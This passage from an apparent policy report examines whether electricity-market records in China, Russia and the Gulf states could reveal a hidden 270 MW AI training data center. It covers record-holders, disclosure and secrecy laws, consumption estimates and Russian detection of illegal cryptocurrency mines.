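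Border readings are therefore most useful in a country such as Luxembourg, which imports most of its electricity. Foreign operators could confirm most of Luxembourg's supply but much less of France's, which comes mainly from French power plants. They could not tell who used the power in either country.

Hirth and colleagues found gaps in the public data on cross-border trade. In 2015 and 2016, only 45 percent of the borders between price zones had complete records of scheduled exchanges, and about a quarter of the data were missing for trade between Bulgaria and Turkey. A verifier would do better to ask the operators on both sides of a border for the meter readings they use to settle their accounts.

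## How independent are China's electricity record-holders?

China's power industry was roughly a single state monopoly until 2002, when the government broke up the State Power Corporation. Most of the corporation's power plants went to five generating groups, and its lines went mainly to two grid companies, State Grid and the smaller China Southern Power Grid. Western Inner Mongolia has its own grid company, which belongs to the regional government.

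In 2015, a second round of reform set up power trading centers, where generators can sell to retailers and large users, and let retailers compete for business customers. The grid companies still run the lines, read the meters and collect most of the money. China therefore has many more record-holders than it would under a state-integrated utility, but one company supplies the most important meter reading to most of the others.

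### How far had the market spread by late 2026?

Spot markets, which reset the price of electricity every 15 minutes or so, are the newest part of the reform. *2026 China Power Market Outlook* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 provincial-level grids had a spot market in operation or on continuous trial by February 2026. The exceptions were Tibet and the area of Beijing, Tianjin and northern Hebei. The second exception matters to a verifier because northern Hebei includes Zhangjiakou, one of the country's main data center clusters.

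Only six provincial markets had completed their trials by February, but several more did so in the fall. Anhui's market was due to start formal operation on September 9 (Sxcoal, *Anhui electricity spot market to begin formal operations from Sep 2026*). Shaanxi's became the tenth provincial market to start formal operation at the end of September (马, 2026, *陕西电力现货市场正式运行*, a local newspaper report), and Fujian's followed on September 30 (尤 and 林, 2026, *福建电力现货市场转入正式运行*). The regional market for the five southern provinces began formal operation on October 24 (戴 and 胡, 2026, *我国首个区域电力市场正式运行*), bringing the total to at least 11 provincial markets and one regional market.

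In 2025, market trades covered 6,640 terawatt-hours, or 64 percent of national consumption (Zheng, *China pushes towards market-driven energy pricing*, 2026). Spot trades made up 12 percent of the volume in October 2026, and longer contracts made up the rest (东方财富网, *1-10月全国电力市场交易电量同比增长18.3%*, 2026). About 81 percent of the electricity stayed within one province. The government wants market trades to reach around 70 percent of consumption by 2030 and plans a unified national market by 2035 (Argus, *China targets national power market unification by 2035*, 2026).

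The southern market has more than 270,000 registered participants, about a quarter of the national total (凤凰网's *南方区域电力市场运行一年* (2026)), so China must have more than a million participants. Nearly all of them hold records only of their own electricity.

### Who holds the records of one data center?

The table lists the main organizations that would hold electricity records for the 270 MW example site if it were in a Chinese province and bought its power through a retailer. The last column is an inference from each organization's ownership and duties.

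| Record-holder | Who appoints its leaders | Whom it answers to | Could it contradict the others in public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid company | The Communist Party's central leadership, or the regional government in western Inner Mongolia | Its state owner and the national energy regulator | Very unlikely |
| Power trading center | Its shareholders, usually led by the grid company | Provincial government and the energy regulator | Unlikely |
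| Large generators | The Party's central leadership for the five national groups, provinces for their own companies | State owners, and stock exchanges if listed | Sometimes, to correct what investors believe |
| Retailer | Its owners, some of them private | Its owners, the trading center and the regulator | About its own losses, but rarely about one customer |
| Provincial energy office | Provincial Party and government leaders | The province and national ministries | No, but it could complain inside the government |
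| Provincial statistics office | Provincial leaders, who consult the national bureau | The province and the national bureau | Not about an identifiable company |
| Data center's owner | Private shareholders, or the state for telecom companies | Its owners and several ministries | Yes, at serious risk to its business |
| Auditor of a listed company | The company's shareholders | Finance ministry and securities regulator | By refusing to approve the accounts |

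Most of these organizations would rely on the same meter. The analyst 随处一顾 (2026) notes in *电力市场政策规则学习笔记* that under the contract market rules in force since March 2026, grid companies supply and maintain the metering data. The national market rules, *电力市场运行基本规则*, also make grid companies responsible for settling charges with market participants. A false reading from the grid company would therefore reach the trading center and the retailer too.

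In Texas, a separate system operator has its own measurements of power flows. In most of China, the control rooms that balance the grid belong to the grid companies, so both sets of measurements are under the same management.

Retailers would also have less reason to complain about a site missing from the accounts than retailers in Texas do. Chinese grid companies generally buy the electricity that their lines lose and recover the cost from business customers at a government-approved loss rate, so the missing site would probably show up mainly as extra losses at the grid company. Caixin Global (2026) reports that retailers in Guangxi lost nearly 370 million yuan (about $56 million) in two months, after many had sold power at fixed prices and the spot price rose. A small unexplained charge would be hard to notice among losses of that size.

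The generators are a better check on total supply because they are separate companies from the grid and each needs payment for what it produces. But they have no record of who used the power. The state also owns most of the large ones, so a government that wanted to underreport supply could order a state-owned generator to accept less money.

Listed companies sometimes contradict a popular story. In May 2026, shares in the state-owned generator Datang International more than doubled after it opened a solar plant in a cloud computing hub in Zhongwei, Ningxia. *China’s AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* (Zhao, Fan and Han) reports that the company issued eight risk warnings telling investors that none of its operating projects combined computing with power. Datang had a duty to correct investors and revealed no state secret in doing so, so the episode is weak evidence of what it would do if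 the government ordered it to keep quiet.

Some officials outside the grid company hold records too. The industry ministry's handbook *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (工业和信息化部, 2024) explains how inspectors check a data center's energy efficiency. They need figures for the energy used by the whole site and by its computing equipment. Inspections begin with a self-assessment by the company being inspected, so the ministry would know little about a site that nobody had declared as a data center.

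Energy regulation involves both provincial and national officials. In Gansu, for example, the provincial industry department leads the drafting of the spot market rules, and a local office of the national energy regulator supervises the market (甘肃省工业和信息化厅's *甘肃电力现货市场管理实施细则*). The regulator's local offices do not answer to provincial governments, so they have some freedom to challenge them. But provincial governments also work closely with grid companies. In Liaoning, the government had State Grid's local subsidiary help revise the market rules, according to 张 (2026).

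### What must the market publish?

A 2024 disclosure rule from the National Energy Administration, China's energy regulator, sorts market information into three levels. The public gets the market rules, total volumes and average prices. Registered market members also get more detailed data on demand, power plants and limits on the grid. A customer's own readings and bills go only to that customer and the organizations that need them for settlement.

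Under the rule, large users are also asked to disclose information such as their industry and transformer capacity, though only market members can see the transformer data. A verifier with a market member's access could look for transformers large enough to supply 300 MW. It would still have to determine whether a self-described metals plant really was one.

The annual report of 广东电力交易中心 (2026), the trading center in Guangdong, is a good example of what the public can see. It gives the total traded in 2025 (654 terawatt-hours, including 459 in direct trades), the average price for buyers (0.38 yuan per kilowatt-hour), and measures of market concentration. The example site would account for about 0.5 percent of the direct trades, and nobody could find it in these figures.

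Researchers inside China can sometimes get much finer data. *电力现货市场改革、可再生能源消纳与火电调峰转型* (张, 王 and colleagues, Peking University, 2026) uses daily data for individual generating units in Shanxi to study the effects of the spot market that opened there in April 2021. A verifier could use such data to test a claim about one plant's output, but not to find an electricity customer.

The trading centers' unpublished records would be more useful. In Shanghai, customers that trade directly do so under their company registration code, according to 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *2026年上海市电力直接交易年度工作方案*. A verifier could match that code to the company's registered owners, but the code doesn't identify the building.

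A draft plan in Guizhou, 贵州省能源局's *贵州省2026年电力市场化交易实施方案*, would bring all business users connected at 10 kilovolts or more into the market. It would also require users and retailers to cover at least 80 percent of the previous year's consumption with longer-term contracts. If the example site had used 2,365 GWh in 2025 and traded directly, the trading center would hold contracts for at least 1,892 GWh. The center would therefore know much of the site's expected use in advance, which a meter reading cannot show. If the site bought through a retailer, its contracts would be part of the retailer's total.

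### How do secrecy laws limit foreign access?

China's Statistics Law prohibits anyone from giving out survey data that could identify a single respondent, or from using the data for anything other than statistics (国家数据局's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025)). The Irish and American statistics offices work under similar limits. The law's maximum fine for a company that gives false answers is 500,000 yuan, or about $75,000 (国家统计局's *数字经济统计监测制度* (2026)), which is less than six hours of electricity would cost the example site. Managers who are public employees can also face disciplinary action, which may worry them more than the fine.

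Other laws could limit what power companies share with a verifier. The State Secrets Law could apply to detailed grid maps or to the electricity use of a military site. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to pass a government security review before they send "important data" abroad, and it bars anyone from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. It is unclear whether a treaty verifier would count as such an agency. A 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law widened the definition of spying to include obtaining documents or data related to national security, so an employee who gave a verifier meter readings without permission could be prosecuted for spying.

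Auditors face similar restrictions. If a Chinese company lists its shares abroad, its auditors must keep their working papers in China and get approval before sending them out of the country.

None of this would stop the Chinese government from sharing records under an agreement, because it could approve the transfer in advance. But if each transfer needed Beijing's approval, officials could compare the records and remove any contradictions before the verifier saw them. Records from eight organizations would then be little better as evidence than records from one. The verifier would be in a stronger position if the agreement required each organization to send its data directly and automatically.

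### How much electricity do Chinese data centers use?

Published estimates show roughly what outsiders can learn without special access. The table draws on Yuan (2025), *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*; *中国绿色算力发展研究报告* (2024), from the government research institute 中国信息通信研究院; Caixin Global's *AI Boom Puts Pressure on China’s Power Grid* (2025); Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*; Xinhua's *China's power use rises as AI, high-tech industries drive demand* (2026); and Zhao and colleagues.

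| Year | Terawatt-hours | Basis of the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 200 | State newspaper report | Yuan |
| 2022 | 77 | Government figure | Yuan |
| 2023 | 150 | Server racks in use | 中国信息通信研究院 |
| 2024 | About 50 | Official "internet data services" category | Xinhua |
| 2024 | 100 | International Energy Agency estimate | Yuan |
| 2024 | 140 | Not stated | Caixin Global |
| 2025 | About 125 | 1.2 percent of national consumption | Rystad Energy |
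| 2025 | 196 | Electricity used for computing | Zhao and colleagues |

These figures cannot all describe the same thing. Consumption almost certainly did not fall by more than half between 2020 and 2022, when companies were building data centers quickly. Zhao and colleagues also give 82 terawatt-hours for 2019, which makes 200 for 2020 hard to believe. The Caixin page that gives 140 for 2024 also cites an analyst whose forecast implies about 100 for that year.

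The official category's shortfall is the easiest to explain, and the explanation doesn't require anyone to have falsified data. The category probably covers companies whose main business is internet data services and leaves out many data centers that belong to banks, telecom companies and government offices. It would also miss data centers that share a building's meter. If the true total for 2024 was between 100 and 140 terawatt-hours, the category missed 50 to 90 terawatt-hours, or the annual use of 21 to 38 example sites.

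Estimates based on the number of server racks depend on how heavily companies use the racks. The research institute's estimate of 150 terawatt-hours for 8.1 million racks works out to an average of 2.1 kilowatts per rack, including cooling. If the average rack had used a third less power, the total would have been 100 terawatt-hours. Zhao and colleagues report that some data centers reach 80 percent utilization right away, while others stay at 10 to 20 percent for years. Wang and colleagues warn that operators may also underreport consumption because of cost or pressure from regulators.

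Differences in today's figures carry over into forecasts. China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026) cites a forecast of 774 terawatt-hours in 2030 by the research firm Wood Mackenzie. The article describes this as nearly four times current use, which implies a current total of about 200 terawatt-hours, yet it also gives an official figure of only 49.4 for the first half of 2026. The China Electricity Council, an industry association, expects about 800 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to 央视网's *人工智能从“训练为主”转向“训练与推理并重” 数字能源新型负荷爆发式增长* (2026). Rystad's forecast of 2.3 percent of national consumption would be about 290 terawatt-hours.

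Even the number of sites is uncertain. Yuan gives 449 data centers at the end of 2023, while The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* gives 633 large ones in operation by 2024 under a single government program. *From Gigabytes to Gigatons* (Jin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides an inventory of Chinese data centers by location. This could help a verifier check a declaration for omissions, but the check would not establish that the inventory itself was complete.

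The one advantage of the official series is speed. The government released its figure for September 2026, 9.8 terawatt-hours, on October 21 (朱 (2026), in *两大新业态贡献近八成用电增量，电力消费增长换了“引擎*), whereas Ireland's annual figures for 2025 came out in July 2026. But the category grew by about 15 terawatt-hours between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The example site would have added 1.2 terawatt-hours to that increase, and few people would have questioned the difference.

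City figures are more revealing. Zhao and colleagues report that computing in Datong used more than 6 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 26.2 percent of the local grid's load. The example site would add roughly 10 percent to the city's total consumption, which is more than its computing load grew that year. Outsiders would probably notice such a jump if the city published figures every year, but the available figures come from a single news article.

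### Does direct supply remove a record-holder?

China is encouraging data centers to take power directly from nearby wind and solar plants. Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) suggests that Beijing wants data centers to absorb surplus renewable power. Caixin Global reports that pilots of direct supply are expanding, though their economics remain poor.

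If a private line carries power from the plant to the data center, the trading center and any retailer may have no record of it. The grid company may have none either, unless its own meters are on the line. Only the plant and the data center would then hold records, and if one company owns both, a single organization holds all of them.

Centrin Data's computing base in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, uses 848 GWh a year from its own wind and solar plants, according to Zhao and colleagues. This averages 97 MW, enough to run about 75,000 H100s, not counting power for cooling. A verifier that had only the grid company's meter readings for such a site could underestimate its computing by that amount.

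Solar power would also change the load profile that the grid company's meter records. A data center that draws a steady 270 MW would take much less from the grid at noon than at midnight, so it would no longer show the flat profile that a verifier would search for. However, wind and solar plants cover a lot of land, so a secret site that depended on them would be easier to see from above.

Many projects described as direct supply may not remove any record-holder. A solar farm can contract to supply a data center through the public grid, and the grid company then still meters both ends. A verifier should therefore ask for the wiring diagram as well as the contract.

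### Would rival officials expose a hidden site?

If the national government is cheating, there is a strong case for treating all of China's record-holders as one. The Party's central leadership chooses the heads of the national grid companies and the five generating groups, and can replace provincial leaders. Private companies also have Party organizations and need official goodwill to stay in business. A single order to all of them is therefore very likely to work, so in the survival model, eight holders have little advantage over one.

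China's two national grid companies are formally separate but far from independent, because the same leadership appoints both chairmen. Both companies measure the power that flows between their territories, and each needs accurate figures to settle with the other. 戴 and 胡 report that the southern market exchanged 19.4 terawatt-hours with State Grid's area during its trial period. If one company falsified the flow to hide a site, the other would have a record that contradicted it, but could not publish that record if the leadership wanted the site hidden.

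Private cheating is a different problem, because Chinese officials often have conflicting interests. Provinces want data centers for investment and prestige. The Strategist describes how they offered subsidies and built far more capacity than they needed, until President Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province had to develop AI and computing power. Some centers in western China run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. A province with empty data centers and large debts might be tempted to let a company break a national limit on training, and the company could use the existing buildings and grid connections. Local concealment has happened before, with cryptocurrency mines in Jiangxi and Yunnan.

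In most provinces, though, State Grid owns the grid company, not the province. Its managers depend on Beijing for their careers and would have little reason to protect a favored local company if Beijing asked them to search for hidden data centers. They could compare all their customers at once, perhaps with the programs that Wang and colleagues describe, which use power consumption to distinguish data centers from other buildings with over 85 percent accuracy. Even at 90 percent accuracy, a search of 10,000 large customers would misclassify about 1,000, so inspectors would have to check the results. The energy regulator's rules, *电力市场监管办法*, also let anyone report violations confidentially, which could help a competitor or an unhappy employee expose a site.

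Western Inner Mongolia is an exception that deserves special attention from a verifier. The regional government owns the grid company there, so it controls the meters, and it also wants investment in the region's two large data center clusters, at Ulanqab and Horinger.

Rivalry can also occasionally expose official lies, when a ministry or a national company benefits from showing that a province's figures are false. But the complaint usually goes to Beijing rather than the public, so a foreign verifier would learn about it only if the national government chose to pass it on. The government would have no reason to do that if the hidden site were its own.

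## Does Russia's electricity market give a verifier independent records?

Russia is a good test of whether a market alone produces independent records. It broke up its electricity monopoly more completely than China did, but the state later regained control of most of the resulting companies.

Until 2008, the monopoly RAO UES owned about 70 percent of Russia's generating capacity and nearly all of its high-voltage grid. Under a law passed in 2003, the government moved most of the fossil-fuel plants into 20 new companies and sold many of them to private and foreign investors, largely to raise money for new plants. Most large hydroelectric plants went to the state-controlled company RusHydro. The nuclear plants had never belonged to RAO UES and stayed with the state.

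A company called the System Operator now balances the grid, and a trading administrator runs the wholesale market and calculates what each participant owes. The trading administrator belongs to the Market Council, an association of generators, retailers and large customers that writes the market's rules. Since 2011, most businesses have paid market-based prices, while households still pay regulated ones.

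In principle, the 270 MW example site would leave almost as many records in Russia as in Texas. The grid company would read its meter, the System Operator would measure the flows around it, and a retailer would send the bills. The site would also be large enough to buy directly on the wholesale market, and if it did, the trading administrator would have records of its hourly purchases. Unlike in most of China, different companies own the control room and the meter.

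### Who owns the record-holders now?

State companies bought back many of the plants that RAO UES had sold. Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, took over most of the plants in Moscow and St. Petersburg, and Inter RAO, also state-controlled, acquired others. Rosseti, a third state-controlled company, now owns the high-voltage lines and most of the regional networks.

Italy's Enel, Germany's E.ON and Finland's Fortum also bought Russian generators during the reform. E.ON's stake later passed to Uniper. In 2022, Enel sold its majority stake to the oil company Lukoil and a Russian investment fund. In April 2023, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that put Uniper's and Fortum's shares under the temporary management of the state property agency. New managers soon replaced the ones the foreign owners had chosen.

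These utilities would have been useful to a verifier because they could keep copies of a plant's output and fuel records in another country. Any older records they still have could serve as a baseline for their former plants but would not cover a site that opened later. Foreign shareholders also lost influence over the grid company. In March 2022, the London Stock Exchange suspended trading in the Federal Grid Company's securities, along with those of other Russian companies (London Stock Exchange's *Russia related sanctions* (2022)).

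The table lists who would hold records of the example site today. The last column is an inference from ownership and from the government's treatment of private owners.

| Record-holder | Who controls it | What it would know | Could it contradict the government in public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosseti | The state | Connection, meter readings and grid losses | Very unlikely |
| System Operator | The state | Flows through power lines and substations | Very unlikely |
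| Trading administrator | The Market Council, where the government has a strong say | Wholesale purchases by the site or its retailer | Very unlikely |
| State-controlled generators | Gazprom, Inter RAO, RusHydro and the nuclear company Rosatom | Their own output | Very unlikely |
| Private generators | Russian investors | Their own output | About unpaid bills, at serious risk to the owners |
| Retailers | A mix of state-controlled and private companies | The customer's name and bills | About money they were owed, but hardly about a secret state site |

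Only the private generators and retailers are very independent, and only a retailer would normally know who the customer was. A single order would very probably bind all of them, so in the survival model, eight record holders would give little more protection than one.

### What could outsiders read before the December 2026 ban?

In early December 2026, the Russian government published a resolution banning the release of much of the country's electricity data. Teraz.sk's *Rusko zakázalo zverejňovať údaje o svojej energetike* (2026) reports that the ban covers the locations and characteristics of power plants and grids, investment projects, electricity consumption, power system operation, and the industry's development plans. Most of the restrictions apply retroactively from September 1, according to Гайдук's *Кремль боїться уваги* (2026), a Ukrainian article that cites Reuters.

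The table compares what was public in 2021 with the situation after the ban, for data that could help a verifier find a large load.

| Data | 2021 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity consumption by region | Published monthly | Banned |
| Plans showing where large new customers would connect | Published | Banned |
| Locations and characteristics of plants and lines | Partly published | Banned |
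| Hourly prices at large grid nodes | Published by the trading administrator | Unclear, since press accounts of the ban do not mention prices |
| Gas use by industry and region | Available in monthly reports | Discontinued in 2022 |

The development plans are probably the greatest loss to a verifier. The energy ministry (Минэнерго России) approved one, *Схема и программа развития электроэнергетических систем России на 2024–2029 годы*, in November 2023. The regional volumes of such plans list large planned customers, the capacity they requested and often the substation that would supply them. A verifier could have searched them for a 300 MW connection whose stated purpose made little sense. A verifier could still use an archived online copy of the 2023 plan to identify older connections, but not ones requested since.

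Consumption data were much less precise. *Единая энергетическая система России* (2020), a monthly review by the System Operator (СО ЕЭС), reported generation, consumption, peak demand and the operation of major hydroelectric plants. The operator's regional offices also announced monthly totals for individual regions. The example site would raise consumption by more than a third in a region that used 6 terawatt-hours a year, but by only 0.2 percent nationally. Enerdata's *Russia's power consumption dipped by 0.8% in 2025, generation fell by 1.2%* (2026) puts national consumption at 1,161 terawatt-hours.

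Some of this information remained public well into the war in Ukraine. AK&M, a Russian news agency, could still report average wholesale prices for April 2023, and a table from СО ЕЭС gave the output of renewable plants in individual regions for November 2025. Опадчий's *Энергосистемы России* (2026), a February presentation by the System Operator's chairman, showed how consumption had changed in each of the seven large regional systems. National consumption over six and a half weeks was 4.5 percent higher than a year earlier, but only 0.7 percent higher after adjusting for the cold weather. The unadjusted increase was about 25 times what the example site would have used in that time.

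An energy ministry agency had already stopped issuing several monthly reports in June 2022, including the one on gas use. It had said of an earlier cut that such data could be used to put pressure on companies (Interfax, 2022). Regional gas figures could have helped a verifier look for a data center that generated its own power. In September 2026, Putin also restricted the publication of data on fuel exports and refining. Meduza's *Putin bans online publication of fuel export and oil refinery processing data* (2026) describes this as an attempt to make sanctions harder to enforce.

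The Russian government says it needs the ban on publishing electricity data to protect power plants and grids, which is plausible because Ukraine has been attacking them. Ukraine has also withdrawn wholesale market data, according to DiXi Group's *The closure of data on the electricity market significantly impairs its transparency*. Whatever the motive, analysts abroad would have fewer figures to compare, and a Russian company that noticed a contradiction could not lawfully publish the data that showed it.

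Companies still keep these records despite the ban, because they need them to run the grid and settle accounts. An AI agreement could therefore require Russia to share them, but the verifier would then depend on data released by the government it was checking.

### How have Russian power companies found hidden cryptocurrency mines?

Cryptocurrency mines, like AI data centers, run computers around the clock, so Russia's search for illegal mines is a natural test of whether electricity records can expose private cheating. Since November 2024, companies and sole traders that mine cryptocurrency have had to register with the tax service. Individuals can mine without registering if they use no more than 6,000 kWh a month, an average of about 8 kW. The limit comes from a government resolution that one citizen challenged in the Supreme Court (Верховный Суд РФ's *Дело № АКПИ25-543* (2025)).

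The government has also banned mining in regions short of power, including much of the North Caucasus and parts of Siberia. Interfax (2026) reports another year-round ban, from July 2026 to the end of 2032, after the Moscow region's energy ministry asked for one there. The region's energy minister estimated that mining used 1,000 MW on Moscow's grid.

Grid companies have a financial reason to look for illegal cryptocurrency mines. They have to buy the electricity that their lines lose, and their regulated income covers only an approved level of losses. An unmetered mine raises those losses, and substation readings can help engineers find it.

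Rosseti Centre (2026) found a mining farm in an abandoned building in the Bryansk region while inspecting sites with high electricity losses. In Makhachkala, the capital of Dagestan, engineers traced an overloaded line to a mining farm that had pushed losses to about 70 percent (ForkLog's *Illegal Mining Farm Overloads Power Grid in Makhachkala*).

The table gives rough loads for these and two other cases. The Novosibirsk and Bryansk estimates assume 3 to 3.5 kW per machine. The Makhachkala figure is an upper limit based on the substation's transformer capacity.

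| Place | Equipment found | Estimated load | Equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novosibirsk, 2024 | More than 3,200 machines | 10 to 11 MW | About 8,000 |
| Makhachkala | Not stated | Below 9 MW | Below 7,000 |
| Krasnoyarsk region, 2026 | 150 units | 1.1 MW | About 850 |
| Bryansk region, 2026 | 42 units | 0.13 to 0.15 MW | About 110 |

Rosseti stopped 130 illegal mining connections in 2024, the largest of them the Novosibirsk farm. Together they caused losses of more than 1.3 billion rubles (ForkLog's *Illegal Cryptocurrency Mining Costs Russia Over 1.3 Billion Rubles in 2024*). Rosseti's North Caucasus company stopped another 83 cases between January and mid-November 2026, 61 of them in Dagestan (РИА Дагестан's *В Дагестане пресекли 61 факт майнинг-воровства электроэнергии на 37 млн рублей* (2026)).

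These searches can find very small loads. In the first half of 2026, Rosseti Centre and its sister company for the Volga region recorded 1,479 cases of illegal electricity use of all kinds, totaling 34.2 million kWh. That is an average of about 5 kW per case over the six months. Together, the cases used less electricity than one 8 MW data center would have used in the same period.

Detection can still be too slow to stop a training run. In the Krasnoyarsk case, someone had tampered with the meter, and the farm ran for about half a year before engineers discovered it, according to Вести.ru's *Ущерб от работы нелегальной криптофермы под Красноярском превысил 18 млн рублей*. A 90-day run could have finished in half that time. The totals also don't show how many farms the companies missed.

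A more serious limitation is that these farms were stealing electricity, which left a gap between the power supplied and the power billed. An AI company could pay for its power, since electricity is a small part of the cost of a large training run. Engineers searching for losses would then have no reason to visit.

### What happens when the customer pays but gives a false purpose?

The crypto mines in the Irkutsk region of Siberia are a closer comparison because many of their operators pay for the electricity but misstate its purpose. Irkutskenergosbyt, a privately owned retailer, has identified around 8,000 illegal mining farms, most of them on household accounts. The trade site Ultramining's *Illegal crypto mining disguised as farm heating* (2026) says that some operators attribute their high consumption to heating for greenhouses or poultry.

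Irkutsk households pay some of the lowest electricity prices in Russia, so the retailer loses money when a business uses a household account. The retailer, a private company, has gone to court to charge such customers the commercial rate. This supports the idea that false labels are easier to expose when someone loses income because of them. But a 6 MW training site would stand out on a household account, so its owner would probably label it industrial and pay the industrial price, which would leave the retailer with no loss to recover.

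Legal mining could itself be a convincing label. www1.ru's *Mining, AI, and Data Centers Begin to Compete for Electricity in Russia* (2026) puts the combined load of data centers and mines at 4 gigawatts, or about 2 percent of national consumption. Running 4 gigawatts all year would take 3 percent, so either the sites run below full load or the two figures use different definitions. The example site would account for about 7 percent of the 4 gigawatts, large enough that inspectors could reasonably visit every mine of its size and check which chips it held. Visiting every 6 MW mine would be much harder.

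Local officials and power companies may also have an interest in hiding a site. Investigators found an illegal crypto-mining farm disguised as an apiary in a forest near Krasnoyarsk. It belonged to a company that a local politician had founded (CNews's *У депутата обнаружена нелегальная майнинг-ферма, замаскированная под пасеку* (2026)). Russia's antitrust service has proposed barring power companies from owning mining property or operating mining infrastructure (CNews's *Электростанциям и электросетям в России запретят владеть имуществом для майнинга криптовалют* (2026)). A power company that owned a hidden site could control both the site's load and the records of it.

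The mining cases support the argument that a state-controlled company can be good at catching private cheating. Rosseti's companies found most of the farms described here by comparing their own records, without needing a competitor to complain. They searched because they were losing money and because the government wanted the farms closed. Both reasons could disappear if the government owned the hidden site, since it could pay Rosseti for the electricity and tell Rosseti's engineers to stay away from the substation.

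### Which foreign record-holders remain?

Grid operators in neighboring countries are the main record-holders that the Russian government cannot order to change their readings, but there are fewer of them than before. Russian electricity sales to the Baltic states and Finland stopped in May 2022, although the Baltic grids remained physically connected to Russia's, according to *As of Sunday, Russian electricity no longer enters the European market* by AST, Latvia's grid operator. In October 2022, the Latvian government suspended electricity trade with Russia and Belarus (AST's *Electricity trade with Russia is no longer possible*). The Baltic states disconnected their grids from Russia's in February 2025, so their operators no longer have cross-border flows with Russia to measure. Ukraine had already disconnected its grid on the day of the 2022 invasion.

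Russia still has power lines to Belarus, Kazakhstan, Georgia, Azerbaijan, Mongolia and China. Belarus is a close ally and might agree to change its figures. Kazakhstan would probably be the most useful to a verifier, because its grid has many connections to Russia's and its state-owned operator answers to a different government. Kazakhstan would still need a reason to risk a dispute with Russia by sharing the data.

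A verifier could confirm only a small part of Russia's electricity supply, even if every neighboring country cooperated, because Russia generates nearly all the power it uses and exports about 1 percent of its output. The government could therefore hide the example site by understating the output of a few state-owned plants, and foreign meter readings would not reveal it.

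## Who outside the state holds electricity records in the Gulf?

In Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar, state-controlled companies own the grids and buy most of the wholesale power, so their records alone would give a verifier little protection against cheating by the state. But foreign companies own shares in many of the power plants, foreign banks finance them, and American companies are helping to build the largest data centers. Some electricity records may therefore be held in Tokyo or London, where a Gulf government can't edit them.

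### Who runs the three power systems?

Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE all use the single-buyer model, but the UAE has several buyers because its emirates organize their own supply. For the UAE, the table covers the two largest emirates. It draws mainly on two legal guides from Chambers, *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026* (2026) for the UAE and *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026 Comparisons* (2026) for Saudi Arabia, and on Oxford Business Group for Qatar.

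| | Saudi Arabia | Abu Dhabi | Dubai | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who generates | Saudi Energy (the former Saudi Electricity Company) and private plants | Project companies, usually 60 percent state-controlled and 40 percent foreign | DEWA and private plants | Project companies, usually with a Qatari majority |
| Who buys wholesale power | Saudi Power Procurement Company (SPPC) | Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC) | DEWA | Kahramaa |
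| Who owns the grid | Saudi Energy | TAQA | DEWA | Kahramaa |
| Who regulates | Saudi Electricity Regulatory Authority | Department of Energy | Supreme Council of Energy and a supervision bureau | Kahramaa |
| What the public can read | Annual totals, tariffs, Saudi Energy's accounts | Annual totals, tariffs, demand forecasts, TAQA's accounts | Annual totals, tariffs, DEWA's accounts | National totals and tariffs |

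To remove the 270 MW example site in Abu Dhabi from the records, the government would need to falsify them at both EWEC, which buys the power and decides which plants run, and TAQA, which delivers it. The government controls both companies, so it could order both to do this. Saudi Arabia has a similar division. According to the International Trade Administration's *Saudi Arabia Country Commercial Guide*, the state took SPPC over from the national utility in 2021, so SPPC now records the purchases and another company bills most customers. In Qatar, Kahramaa could change almost all records of what happens to the power once it leaves the plant, and no separate regulator would check the changes.

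None of the three countries publishes anything like ERCOT's data on individual market participants. According to Chambers, the UAE does not generally require public hearings on power plants or lines, so local opponents have fewer documents to study than they would in Memphis. Saudi Arabia has a separate electricity tariff for cloud computing, which data centers must identify themselves to get, but a hidden data center could pay a different rate.

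### What can the foreign owners of one plant see?

Foreign companies often hold about 40 percent of a Gulf power plant. In Qatar, Japanese and Korean companies together own 40 percent of the Facility E plant (MEED's *Kahramaa tenders Facility E assessor package*), and Japan's Marubeni and France's TotalEnergies together own 40 percent of the Al Kharsaah solar plant (EIA, 2025). In Saudi Arabia, South Korea's Kepco was part of the team that won contracts for two 1,800 MW gas plants (MEED's *Saudi Arabia signs $9.3bn of power deals*, 2024).

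Umm Al Houl, a 2,520 MW gas plant in Qatar that also desalinates seawater, is an example of what foreign part-owners can see. According to Power Technology, the Japanese companies Mitsubishi and JERA own 20 percent and 10 percent of the plant, and Qatari organizations own the rest. Mitsubishi Corporation (2015) announced a 25-year contract to sell the plant's power and water to Kahramaa. The Japanese government's development bank, JBIC, agreed to lend up to about $1.27 billion, and several Japanese commercial banks also lent money.

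Gulf power contracts are rarely public, so the table below is an inference from the usual terms of such contracts and loans.

| Information about the plant | Foreign shareholders | Lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity sold | Hourly readings | Periodic totals |
| Gas burned and water produced | Detailed records | Periodic totals, with more on request |
| Availability and breakdowns | Detailed records | Regular reports, because income depends on them |
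| Payments from Kahramaa | Invoices and receipts | Accounts and bank balances |
| Kahramaa's orders to raise or lower output | Yes | Rarely |
| Which customer used the power | No | No |

These records would make it hard to divert power before the sale. Suppose Umm Al Houl generated 1,800 MW and 270 MW of it went to a data center ahead of the meter where Kahramaa buys the power. The invoices would show 1,530 MW, but the plant would burn enough gas for 1,800. The Japanese owners' engineers would almost certainly notice a 15 percent drop in apparent efficiency, although they would have to allow for the energy that desalination uses. To hide the diversion, the state would need their cooperation or false gas records.

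As in any single-buyer system, the plant's owners learn nothing about what happens to the power after they sell it. Gulf contracts pay plants partly for being available, whether or not the buyer needs the power, so a foreign owner would have little reason to question an unusual pattern of output.

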